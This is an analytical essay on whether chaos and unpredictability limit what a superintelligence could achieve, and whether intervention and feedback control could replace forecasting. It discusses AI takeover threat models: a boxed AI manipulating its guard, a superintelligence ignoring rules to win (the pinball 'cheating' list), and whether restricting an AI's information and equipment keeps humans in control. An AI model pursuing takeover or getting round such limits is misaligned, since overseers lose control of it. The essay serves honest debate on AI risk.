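# Can a Superintelligence Get Around the Limits of Prediction by Intervening?

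## What limits prediction, and how acting differs from forecasting

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than any human or group of humans at almost all cognitive work. Discussions of what one could do often assume that it would see far into the future, since foresight seems like something that should improve with intelligence. The idea goes back to at least 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it at once. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect.

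*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes Laplace and uses chaos to argue against him. It defines a superintelligence as having any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power consistent with the laws of physics. This definition is more generous than the usual one, which is useful because whatever such a system cannot do, a less capable one cannot do either.

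A chaotic system, in the technical sense used here, follows fixed rules with no randomness, but tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If it starts twice from exactly the same state, it will behave the same way both times. ChaosBook, a graduate textbook, contrasts this with radioactive decay, where the starting state only partly determines the future and the rest depends on noise. Chaotic systems are hard to predict because nobody ever knows the exact starting state.

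Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered by accident in 1961 that tiny differences in starting conditions can grow into large differences in simulated weather. The American Institute of Physics' *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024) describes the accident. Lorenz wanted to rerun part of a simple computer simulation of the weather, so he typed in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer worked to six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so the rerun started from slightly different numbers. After about a month of simulated time, the new weather looked nothing like the old.

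### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is a good example because the physics needs only school geometry. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) simplifies the table to three round disks at the corners of a triangle, on a flat, frictionless board. The ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. How many bounces ahead can anyone predict its path?

Two balls approach a round disk of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is round, they strike its surface at slightly different angles. A ball whose path runs a distance b to one side of the disk's centre strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so db = R cos θ dθ. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it came in, which doubles the difference, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk,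 they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals [2L / (R cos θ)] db. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new distance is at least 2L/R times the old one.

Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, so every bounce makes the error at least five times larger.

Now suppose the launcher places the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. After six bounces the error is less than two thousandths of a millimetre. After nine it is a fifth of a millimetre, still too small for a player to notice. After twelve it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball would have hit the next disk dead centre, the other misses it altogether. These figures assume that the error grows fivefold at each bounce, which is the slowest growth the geometry allows. A glancing blow spreads the paths faster, and the calculation leaves out any error in the ball's speed or direction at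 launch.

Heninger thinks even a better launcher could not aim more finely than the width of an atom, and appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which pinning down an object's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. This step is looser than the rest of the argument, because the principle matters most for light objects and a pinball is heavy. On a rough calculation, for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, quantum mechanics alone would permit an aim some ten million times finer than an atom, though it is unclear what the "edge" of a steel ball means at that scale, when its own atoms are moving. Even that much extra precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

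### The predictability horizon

The same reasoning works for any chaotic system. Call the starting error δ₀. If errors grow exponentially, then after a time t the error is

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow in that system. Decide how large an error is tolerable, and call that Δ. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ. Setting δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

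T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

ChaosBook gives the same formula with the size of the whole system as the tolerance. The result is the predictability horizon, the time at which the error can't grow any further and a forecast of the system's exact state is no better than its long-run statistics. Heninger and Johnson put this horizon at about ten days for the weather, after which the historical record for a given place is a better guide than a simulation.

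For the pinball it is convenient to count time in bounces, so that λ = ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the radius of a disk, the formula gives these horizons:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ metre (roughly a proton) | 19.0 |

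The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. A measurement ten times better adds ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces, however good the measurement was to begin with. Each further bounce therefore requires five times more precision than the one before. Intelligence can extend the horizon only through better instruments, which reduce δ₀, or a better model. Heninger guesses that a superintelligence with finer cameras and better machining might out-predict people beyond the eighth bounce or so. That advantage would last about four more bounces.

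Some cautions apply. The exponent is an average, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives an example of how much an average can hide: an error that grows by factors of 4, 3, ⅓, 4 and 2 in five successive steps has doubled per step on average, though in the third step it shrank. A forecaster who knows which stretches are calm can do better there than the average suggests. Strictly, too, the exponent describes only infinitely small errors, and real errors have a size. (Lorenz argued in 1969 that in some systems the true position is worse than the formula, with a horizon that no improvement in measurement could push back beyond a fixed date.)

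A chaotic system can still be predictable on scales that matter, so an argument that a system is chaotic is of little use without the rate at which errors grow. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but their errors take millions of years to grow appreciably. The slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts its characteristic time at probably no less than 100,000 years. The same page gives a characteristic time of less than a second for chaos among neurons in the brain.

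### Accidents and opponents

Chaos is the best understood source of unpredictability, but two other sources need separate treatment.

One limit on prediction is contingency in human affairs, where a large outcome depends on a small accident. The mathematician Norbert Wiener liked the nursery rhyme in which the loss of a horseshoe nail leads, by way of a horse, a knight and a battle, to the loss of a kingdom. According to the American Institute of Physics, he used it against people who hoped to compute the weather. But the rhyme is about a war, and a war has no equations like those that yield a value of λ for a pinball table. Nobody can say how fast the effects of a lost nail would grow, or whether they would die out because the kingdom had spare nails.

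There is little evidence on chaos at the scale of society. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds the clearest signs of it in road traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid and whose flow can vary chaotically. It leaves the question of whether one person can have a lasting effect on history to historians. It seems that some events depend on one person in this way and others do not, and that the horizon formula cannot be used to tell which.

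The other source is people or machines that do not want to be predicted. A general hides his plans, but a spy might still find them. If a rock-paper-scissors player rolls a die to pick each throw, a spy has nothing to find, because the choice does not exist until the die lands. Financial markets produce a milder version of this without anybody intending it. AI Impacts notes that traders have a strong incentive to look for patterns in prices and trade on them, and that this trading makes the patterns disappear.

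In this case, trying to predict the system can make it harder to predict. Weather does not change because meteorologists use a larger computer, but an opponent who learns that someone is predicting his moves has a reason to randomize them. Better measurement, which helps a little against chaos, may not help here and may even make things worse.

### The player with flippers

Heninger's calculation is a forecast for a ball that nobody touches after launch. A real pinball table has flippers, and some people are extremely good at using them.

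Heninger describes how a professional pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, holds it there, and then shoots it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, where the player catches it again. This keeps the ball away as much as possible from the disks at the top, where its path is chaotic. The player only needs to predict where the ball will go on this shot, not where it will be twelve bounces from now. Each catch removes the error built up during the last shot, because a ball at rest on a flipper is in a known place no matter how it got there. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes the skill more generally as keeping the machine in states from which the expert can continue to control it.

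(Heninger finds the result rather boring to watch, and notes that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses. He guesses that the designers were trying to put the chaos back.)

Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* sorts controllers by the information they use. An open-loop controller does not measure what it controls. It follows a plan fixed in advance, like a toaster that runs for two minutes regardless of the state of the bread. A closed-loop, or feedback, controller measures the result of each action and uses the measurement to correct the next one, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

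The difference matters a great deal when errors grow. Suppose a player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and wants it to follow a particular path among the disks. With open-loop control, the player aims and launches the ball but can't correct it afterwards. The error is half a millimetre after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two and 12.5 mm after three, and at the fourth bounce the plan is useless. Now suppose the player can nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path after every bounce, perhaps with a magnet under the board. The disks still multiply every error by five, but each nudge corrects the error before the next bounce, so it never grows beyond half a millimetre, however many bounces there are.

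The Caltech page for Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* defines feedback as two systems connected so that each influences the other. The ball and a player together form a different system from the ball alone, so a theorem about how fast errors grow for the ball alone does not carry over to the combined system.

Steering a pinball with a magnet requires a magnet that is strong and fast enough. According to AI Impacts, corrections must arrive faster than the Lyapunov time (1/λ), in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. They must also reach the place where the disturbances enter. A pinball player has no magnet, so while the ball is among the disks, the player can only wait or shake the table, which the machine penalises. Skilled players keep the ball away from the disks most of the time. This differs from steering the ball through the chaos, and it works only if players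 can score in a calm part of the table.

People who worry about superintelligence fear a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one agent achieve complete world domination. A plan on that scale would have to cope with weather, markets, accidents and the choices of people trying to stop it. Heninger and Johnson take the limits of prediction as a reason to think that intelligence has ceilings on the tasks that matter. A short reply, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, accepts those limits but denies that they would prevent a takeover. Both sides can accept the pinball calculation, but they disagree about whether a limit on how far an agent can forecast also limits what it can achieve.

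## The case that unpredictability caps what intelligence can achieve

A task can limit how well any player does, however intelligent. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, it was possible to play much better than the best humans, and computers began to surpass them in 1997. A superintelligence would also have little advantage over a person at pinball if the player had to plan many bounces ahead, because that is too hard for either of them.

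Heninger and Johnson use chaos to prove that some tasks resemble pinball. Doing well at a task often means predicting the result of each available choice. No agent can do that reliably past the predictability horizon of a chaotic system, so extra intelligence helps very little there. They write that "even unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill when interacting with the world."

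One casualty is a certain kind of story about superintelligence. In the version that AI Impacts gives, an AI locked in a box says something to the person guarding it, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, and at the end of it tiny factories have the power to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan ridiculous, since somewhere along the chain it must pass through something that nobody can predict. (Heninger and Johnson admit that they never found the story in writing and that few people's worries depend on it.)

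They care more about the balance of ability in a struggle for control. A superintelligence might have little advantage over humans if they are already close to the ceiling on many of the skills such a struggle requires, but humans are in serious trouble if they are far below it.

### When the averages fail too

Knowing how often each outcome occurs may be enough for an agent, even if it can't predict exactly what will happen. For example, nobody can predict which disk a pinball will hit on its twentieth bounce, but recording enough games shows how often it hits each disk. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can predict such statistics for fairly simple chaotic systems, and they expect that a superintelligence would do it better. But they also describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics may be unpredictable.

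Chaos is non-stationary when its statistics change unpredictably over time. An example is a pinball table whose disks slide a little whenever the ball hits them, and stay where they stop. Each game changes the table for the next, so last month's record becomes a poor guide to next month's games. Chaos is multistable when a system can settle into several patterns of behaviour, depending on how it starts. An example is a table with two separate chambers, where the first dozen bounces decide which chamber the ball permanently drops into. Each chamber has its own reliable averages, but a forecaster has to predict the dozen bounces to know which averages apply.

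A forecaster can still put odds on each chamber of the two-chamber table, so the loss is not always total. Heninger and Johnson also say that a few patterns can survive even in these cases, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is spread across eddies of different sizes. A superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the information that the chaos has destroyed.

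AI Impacts also concedes elsewhere that most of the systems people care about have many variables, and that it is hard to prove whether or when such systems are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system, arrange things so that it doesn't matter, or choose which chaotic pattern the system will follow. AI Impacts therefore expects there to be fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones, and thinks that somebody would have to check each case.

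These concessions weaken the argument. The proof covers forecasts of a system that the forecaster leaves alone. It caps what an agent can achieve only if the agent can't engineer the chaos away, which Heninger and Johnson don't prove.

### The AI chief executive

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reach a similar conclusion in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) by looking at how people run companies. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but no one can judge a chief executive's ten-year strategy with any confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence helps much more with the engineer's kind of work. In their words, "there are diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons."

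The pinball table roughly illustrates why. Suppose one player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a rival can place it to within the width of an atom. By the horizon formula, the first player's forecast lasts about three bounces and the rival's about twelve. Both forecasts are good for the first three bounces. The rival has a large advantage from the fourth to the twelfth, but after that the rival's guess is no better than the first player's. Barak and Edelman expect much the same in complicated human affairs, where sophisticated methods would beat simple ones by a wide margin at first and later do no better than a rule of thumb. They cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to work on questions that are too hard for a simple rule but not so hard that no method helps.

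Barak and Edelman also object to the usual picture of a contest between an AI and humanity, because people would have AI systems of their own. These could be short-term AI, which is Barak and Edelman's term for AI that does work people can judge piece by piece, such as writing software, designing proteins or executing trades. So they compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with a company run entirely by AI.

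An "AI advisor" might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could follow that reasoning and check the market share afterwards. An "AI CEO" would follow a strategy with no short explanation, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen after searching an enormous number of possible moves and replies. The directors would have to trust it blindly for years. A chess program can rely on its search because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. In business, accidents and other people's unexpected actions keep disrupting plans, so looking twenty moves ahead is worth much less. Barak and Edelman argue that even if somebody could build an AI that plans this way, it would not have much of an advantage over humans with good short-term AI.

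(Other parts of their essay rest on how researchers trained AI systems in 2022, and have dated. The argument about horizons doesn't depend on those parts.)

Two readers raised good objections in the comments. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan gives an advantage. The other doubted that engineers and scientists have short horizons. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, think mostly about the next quarter.

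### Evidence from Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman support their claim with data from Sweden, where the army used to test almost every man at about age 18. *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked those scores to later careers. The cognitive test is much like an IQ test and gives a score from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5. Barak and Edelman took the following averages for men from the study and converted them to standard deviations, which show how far each group is above the general population.

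| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the population | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| CEOs, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
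| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if raw processing power were the key to leadership, companies and countries would draw their leaders from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores, about three standard deviations above average, but they plainly don't. It also seems unlikely that companies are failing to look for cleverer people, given what they pay their leaders.

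One of several problems with this inference is that, among both chief executives and politicians, those with more to plan for have higher scores. Barak and Edelman count a decision as long-horizon if it reaches far across time or across large numbers of people, so the head of a company with 250 employees presumably makes longer-horizon decisions than the head of a company with 15. In the table, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same pattern in Swedish politics, where elected politicians outscore the candidates who lose, and mayors outscore ordinary councillors.

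Comparing different careers is harder, because each selects people differently. Swedish universities admit students by their school grades, so doctors have gone through an academic selection that mayors don't have to. A high average score among doctors may reflect what it takes to get into medical school more than what it takes to treat patients.

Leaders also need other abilities. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied the cognitive scores, noncognitive scores (from a psychologist's interview) and height of nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three measures combined. They found that noncognitive ability was the trait that most distinguished chief executives from other highly skilled professionals. A job that demands two traits at once will not get the extreme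 of either. If the traits were unrelated, a person in the top 3% on both would be about as rare as a person in the top 0.1% on one. AI Impacts makes the same point about charisma, arguing that if companies have to trade some intelligence for it, that alone would explain the Swedish data.

Some able people may not want to be chief executives. An earlier version of *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* reports that more than a hundred other managers and executives outrank the median large-company chief executive on the measured traits. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested to the news site Science Norway that many of the cleverest workers may think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money.

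The pay data partly support Barak and Edelman. Pay rises almost linearly with the three traits, and the benefit shows no sign of leveling off at the top. But the correlations are fairly low, so most of the differences in pay come from something else. All of these men are also within the ordinary human range, so even if an extra point on an army test does little for a mayor, a system far more intelligent than any human could still gain a lot from its intelligence.

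Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts agree with Barak and Edelman about chaos but raise a further objection. When detailed forecasting fails, the best available method is to use rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman assume that applying these takes only modest skill, but Heninger and Johnson reply that finding good rules and knowing when to use them can be very difficult. A long horizon reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but it need not reduce the intelligence required to do as well as possible. They think it unlikely that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On their reading, the argument implies that the gap between the two is smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

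### Forecasting, persuasion and irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that humans are already about as good as anything could be at some of the tasks that matter most for a takeover. Their reason is what they call irreducible error, the error that remains because the events themselves are partly random. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and nothing anyone could find out beforehand would make the result any more certain. The best possible forecaster says 70%, and over many such elections the favourite still loses 30% of the time.

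They expect AI to do little better than trained people at two tasks of this kind, especially when those people work in teams and use simple software. The first is forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. The second is persuading people to act against their own interests, which they distinguish from persuading people to agree with a statement when they lose nothing by agreeing. Like Barak and Edelman, they compare AI with people who have AI to help them. Both arguments assume that the tools do not work against the people using them.

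It is hard to know how far prediction error can be reduced, because error is irreducible only relative to some body of information. An election that looks like a weighted coin toss to someone who has the polls may look much less random to someone who has also read the voters' messages. People's failure to predict better shows that the task is hard for them, but it can't show that they are near the limit.

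Narayanan and Kapoor add that they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen) and limited patience. This could matter a lot, because a machine that was well calibrated and never tired might consistently beat people without any deeper insight into politics.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, treats both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. If that were right, Narayanan and Kapoor could still keep most of their thesis, because their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says its core is how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact. The argument for a ceiling is more vulnerable because it assumes that people are near the limit of forecasting and persuasion. If machines clearly outperform people at these tasks, that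 assumption is false.

### Complexity as a delay

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to transform science but thinks unpredictability limits what it can achieve. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good when it has run out of planes. Amodei similarly asks how much extra intelligence would help with a task when something else is in short supply.

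One of his limiting factors is "intrinsic complexity". Even an incredibly powerful AI, he writes, could predict only marginally further ahead than today's computers in a chaotic system such as the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. He suspects that a national economy is a bit like this too, and doubts that an AI could run one from the centre. (He reports a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, that companies like Walmart and Uber may now hold enough central information to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could.)

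But Amodei expects that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" most of its obstacles, with exceptions such as physical laws. Human metabolism is so complex that biologists struggle to change one part of it predictably. He credits much of the progress in biology to a few tools that overcome this complexity, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and thinks that many more talented researchers could find such tools ten times as fast. Similarly, several East Asian governments achieved growth of about 10% a year by acting on a few important factors, without controlling the whole economy.

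This makes complexity more a cause of delay than a ceiling. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that anyone could be confident most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable, when AI might put more intellectual labour into them than civilization has ever put into anything. Another asks why tools that cut through complexity should exist only in biology. Amodei doesn't claim that they do, but his best evidence comes from biology, where no opponent changes the problem once somebody has solved it.

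### Does the argument prove too much?

The short reply to Heninger and Johnson that accepts their limits on forecasting also raises a more general objection. If a superintelligence can't outwit humanity because chaos is common, plans need predictions, and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long, then humans, who live in the same chaotic world with much less intelligence, shouldn't be able to achieve much either. Yet humans have built cities, cured diseases and driven other species to extinction.

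The complaint refutes a crude version of the argument, in which chaos makes long-range success impossible. Heninger and Johnson instead say that chaos sets an upper limit on certain skills, and they accept that the same limit applies to humans, who can't forecast next month's weather either. However, a shared limit protects humans only if they are already close to it.

Defenders of the argument can answer that humans succeeded by using the regularities that were easiest to find, and that what remains is mostly chaos. A superintelligence would then arrive too late to repeat that success. They may be right, but this is a claim about how much undiscovered order the world contains, which no theorem about chaos can establish. It must also be consistent with the progress that nearly everyone expects humans to keep making.

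History gives some reason to doubt that the easy regularities are used up. Barak and Edelman note that since the scientific revolution, economic output has grown about 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure in space have grown a trillion-fold, with no improvement in the human brain. They take this as evidence that shared knowledge matters more than individual intelligence. The growth is also evidence that a person in 1500 who thought the easy regularities were used up would have been badly wrong. CRISPR is a more recent example. According to Amodei, biologists had known of the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

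None of this changes the low limit on how well anyone can forecast the weather or a pinball's path. For other tasks, someone defending the claim that unpredictability caps what intelligence can achieve would have to show that humans have found most of what there is to find, and that a more intelligent agent could not avoid or change the chaotic part of the problem.

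## The case that acting can replace forecasting

The idea that people might control what they cannot predict is older than chaos theory. In *Birds and Frogs* (2009), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled hearing it around 1950 in a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was building a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study. Von Neumann said the computer would let people divide the atmosphere at any moment into stable and unstable regions: "Stable regions we can predict. Unstable regions we can control."

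Von Neumann thought unstable regions of the atmosphere would be easy to control, because small disturbances there can have large effects, so a small push in the right place would send them in any direction people wanted. A fleet of aeroplanes would carry smoke generators, and the smoke would absorb sunlight, warming or cooling the air where it mattered most. To stop a hurricane, forecasters would find the instability early and cool that patch of air before it rose and formed a vortex. He expected computers to be good enough for this within ten years, and weather control to be routine during the 1960s. Jule Charney, who led the meteorologists on the project, doubted that the computer could solve the mysteries of the weather.

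The remark is better known in another form: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." This wording comes from Dyson's earlier book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), and Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* warns that it is Dyson's description of von Neumann's idea, not a direct quotation. The 2009 wording is about regions of the atmosphere, while the 1988 wording, read on its own, seems to cover every unstable process, including markets and wars. Only the broader claim would help much in an argument about superintelligence, and it is unclear whether von Neumann ever made it.

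Von Neumann was more careful in print. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he proposed changing the climate by changing how much of the sun's energy the Earth keeps. His example was Krakatoa, a volcano whose 1883 eruption left dust in the stratosphere for about three years. He estimated that if the dust had stayed for fifteen years, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit, and that the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. People could also melt an ice field by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over it, so that it reflected less sunlight. He thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system.

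He wrote that "the main difficulty" was predicting in detail what such a drastic intervention would do. He believed that meteorologists would soon know enough to predict this, but he did not suggest that control was possible without prediction. The plan in the lecture also depends on prediction, though less obviously, because the pilots have to know where to release the smoke and what the air will do next.

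### Dyson's objection

Dyson thinks the plan failed because von Neumann did not know about chaos. An unstable atmosphere is very often chaotic, and a small push usually turns one chaotic motion into another that is just as unpredictable, rather than into a stable one. Someone who cools a patch of air may well prevent one hurricane, but can't tell whether the new weather will include a worse one.

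(Von Neumann died six years before Lorenz published his discovery. Dyson had less excuse. In 1943 he heard the mathematician Mary Cartwright describe the same behaviour in the amplifiers of early radar sets, but it never occurred to him that it might have something to do with the weather.)

The pinball table shows when this objection works. Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and pushes it sideways by a tenth of a millimetre. Each bounce off a disk multiplies both the push and the uncertainty by about five. After three bounces, the push has moved the ball by about 12.5 mm, but the player's uncertainty about where it would have been without the push has also grown to about 12.5 mm. The player therefore can't tell whether the push made the path better or worse.

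Now suppose the player pushes the ball by a millimetre. After two bounces this has moved it 25 mm, enough to turn a dead-centre hit on a disk into a miss, while the uncertainty is only 2.5 mm. Most of that displacement comes from the instability, much as von Neumann hoped. But after another two bounces the uncertainty will be 62.5 mm, so the player has to look and push again before then.

Dyson's objection holds for a push no larger than the agent's uncertainty about the system's state, and for a single push with no follow-up. It doesn't apply to an agent that keeps measuring and pushing, and in 1990 physicists published a method for controlling chaotic systems in roughly this way. The objection is still serious for the weather, because the agent would repeatedly need to know the state of the atmosphere over a huge area, with errors smaller than its own pushes.

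### Plans that need no long forecast

Von Neumann wanted to exploit instability. Most current critics of Heninger and Johnson make the simpler argument that a good plan may not need the impossible forecast.

On LessWrong, one reader of their post observed that people deal with the weather both by predicting it and by finding ways to cope with whatever comes, such as putting roofs on their houses. In this reader's view, intelligence is acting to make the outcomes one wants more likely, and prediction is only one way to do this. Another reader imagined having a trustworthy superintelligence to consult. A sensible person would ask it for a plan to solve their problem, not for a prediction of something unpredictable, and it would come up with a plan that didn't rely on such predictions.

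In a long comment on Heninger's pinball article, a reader asks what the twelve bounces have to do with skill. Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion if the calculation had come out at 13 bounces, or 1,200, so the number doesn't seem to support it. The commenter also gives a counterexample to any general rule that an unpredictable environment limits how well an agent can do in it. Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One leads into a world so chaotic that nobody can predict even the next step, and the other gives the largest reward available. The best agent takes the second action every time and never has to learn anything about the chaos.

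That refutes the general rule, but only because the example's inventor included a second action, and real problems may not have one. The commenter's best real case is hurricane damage. An agent that wants to reduce it could try to stop storms from forming or steer them once they form. If neither works, it could change tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that governments no longer subsidise building on exposed coasts. This last plan requires knowing that hurricanes will keep hitting those coasts, but not when. The hard part would be political, because the new rules would have to get past the people who own houses there.

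The comment also lists ways to get a high pinball score: pay a professional to play, move the ball with magnets from outside the machine, open the back and switch to operator mode, or fake a photograph of the score. All of these are cheating, but a superintelligence with something at stake would have no reason to respect the rules of pinball.

The commenter also claims that speed, power and quality of prediction can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but engineers hold it in place with control systems that are very fast and not very sophisticated. The short reply to Heninger and Johnson gives a similar example. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking it at a high enough frequency can force it to stand upright. Even AI Impacts accepts that an AI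 could beat a person at pinball by reacting faster.

A weaker part of the comment is its claim that chaotic systems must be extremely insensitive at some points because they are so sensitive at others, which would let an agent keep to the calm parts. Many systems do have calm parts, but a system can be chaotic without them. Heninger's disks have none, and a pinball player can rest the ball on a flipper only because the designer included flippers.

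### Changing the problem

The writer Gwern Branwen answers a closely related argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. For many problems, the computing power needed grows so steeply with the size of the problem that a far more powerful machine could solve only slightly larger ones. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Some critics of AI risk conclude from this that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people.

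Gwern replies that hardly anyone needs an exact answer to the hardest version of such a problem. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Settling for an approximate answer does not work against chaos, because even a small error in the starting position gives a completely wrong path after a dozen bounces.

Another of Gwern's escapes, changing the problem, does carry over. A robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around a warehouse, but if the owner paints white lines on the floor or sticks barcodes to it, the robot can always locate itself. The owner has changed the surroundings so that the robot has very little to predict, without building a better predictor. This is perhaps the most plausible meaning of von Neumann's line, which Gwern quotes here with a note that the wording may not be exact.

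Because there are so many possible ways to go around a chaotic system or alter it, the short reply to Heninger and Johnson places the burden of proof on the sceptics, who must rule out every one. Nobody has done this, and it is hard to see how anybody could. But a route that nobody has ruled out may still not exist, so the argument does not establish the reply's flat claim that chaos would not prevent a takeover.

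### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People who cannot predict what a superintelligence would do might still be able to predict that it would succeed. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues this under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Nobody who plays against the chess program Stockfish 17 can predict its moves, because that would take someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but everybody can predict that it will win. The supplement argues that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it likewise becomes harder to predict their exact steps but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

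This may seem puzzling, since the moves produce the result. A footnote explains that the rules of chess determine everything that follows from a position, but no player, not even Stockfish, can work it all out. A stronger player knows more of it. So if Stockfish seems to blunder, its opponent should suspect they have missed something in the position rather than become hopeful.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a chess example of how quickly this kind of advantage builds up. Going by their ratings, the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, at his peak. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

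However, chess has no hidden information and no noise. A weaker opponent can't predict Stockfish's moves, but Stockfish can predict their consequences fairly well. Chaos makes the consequences of an action unpredictable to everyone, including a superintelligence. So although the chess example shows that an observer can sometimes predict success without predicting the steps, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would succeed at tasks where it can't predict the results of its own actions.

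Suppose a coin toss decides half of all chess games. Komodo's chance of winning a single game falls from 94% to 72%, and its chance of winning a five-game match falls from 99.8% to about 86%. Over a hundred games, it would still almost certainly come out ahead. How far noise protects the weaker side therefore depends on whether the struggle is more like a single game or a long match, and on whether the loser of a game can play again.

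The players in a chess game also begin with equal forces. In the comments on Heninger's article, one reader pointed out that even an infinitely intelligent player of the board game Go would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. The reader concluded that people can control an AI by limiting its information and equipment. Another reader replied that the AI only has to beat humans, not physics, and that plenty of people are trying to give AI systems as much information and equipment as they can.

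### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, but they part on seven questions:

- How much prediction does control need? One LessWrong reader holds that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. The controllers in fusion reactors suggest that a very short forecast may be enough if the agent is fast.
- What can more data buy? The bounce or two that a much better measurement adds at pinball is a poor return for a forecaster, but it might be all that an agent needs if it can act again in that time.
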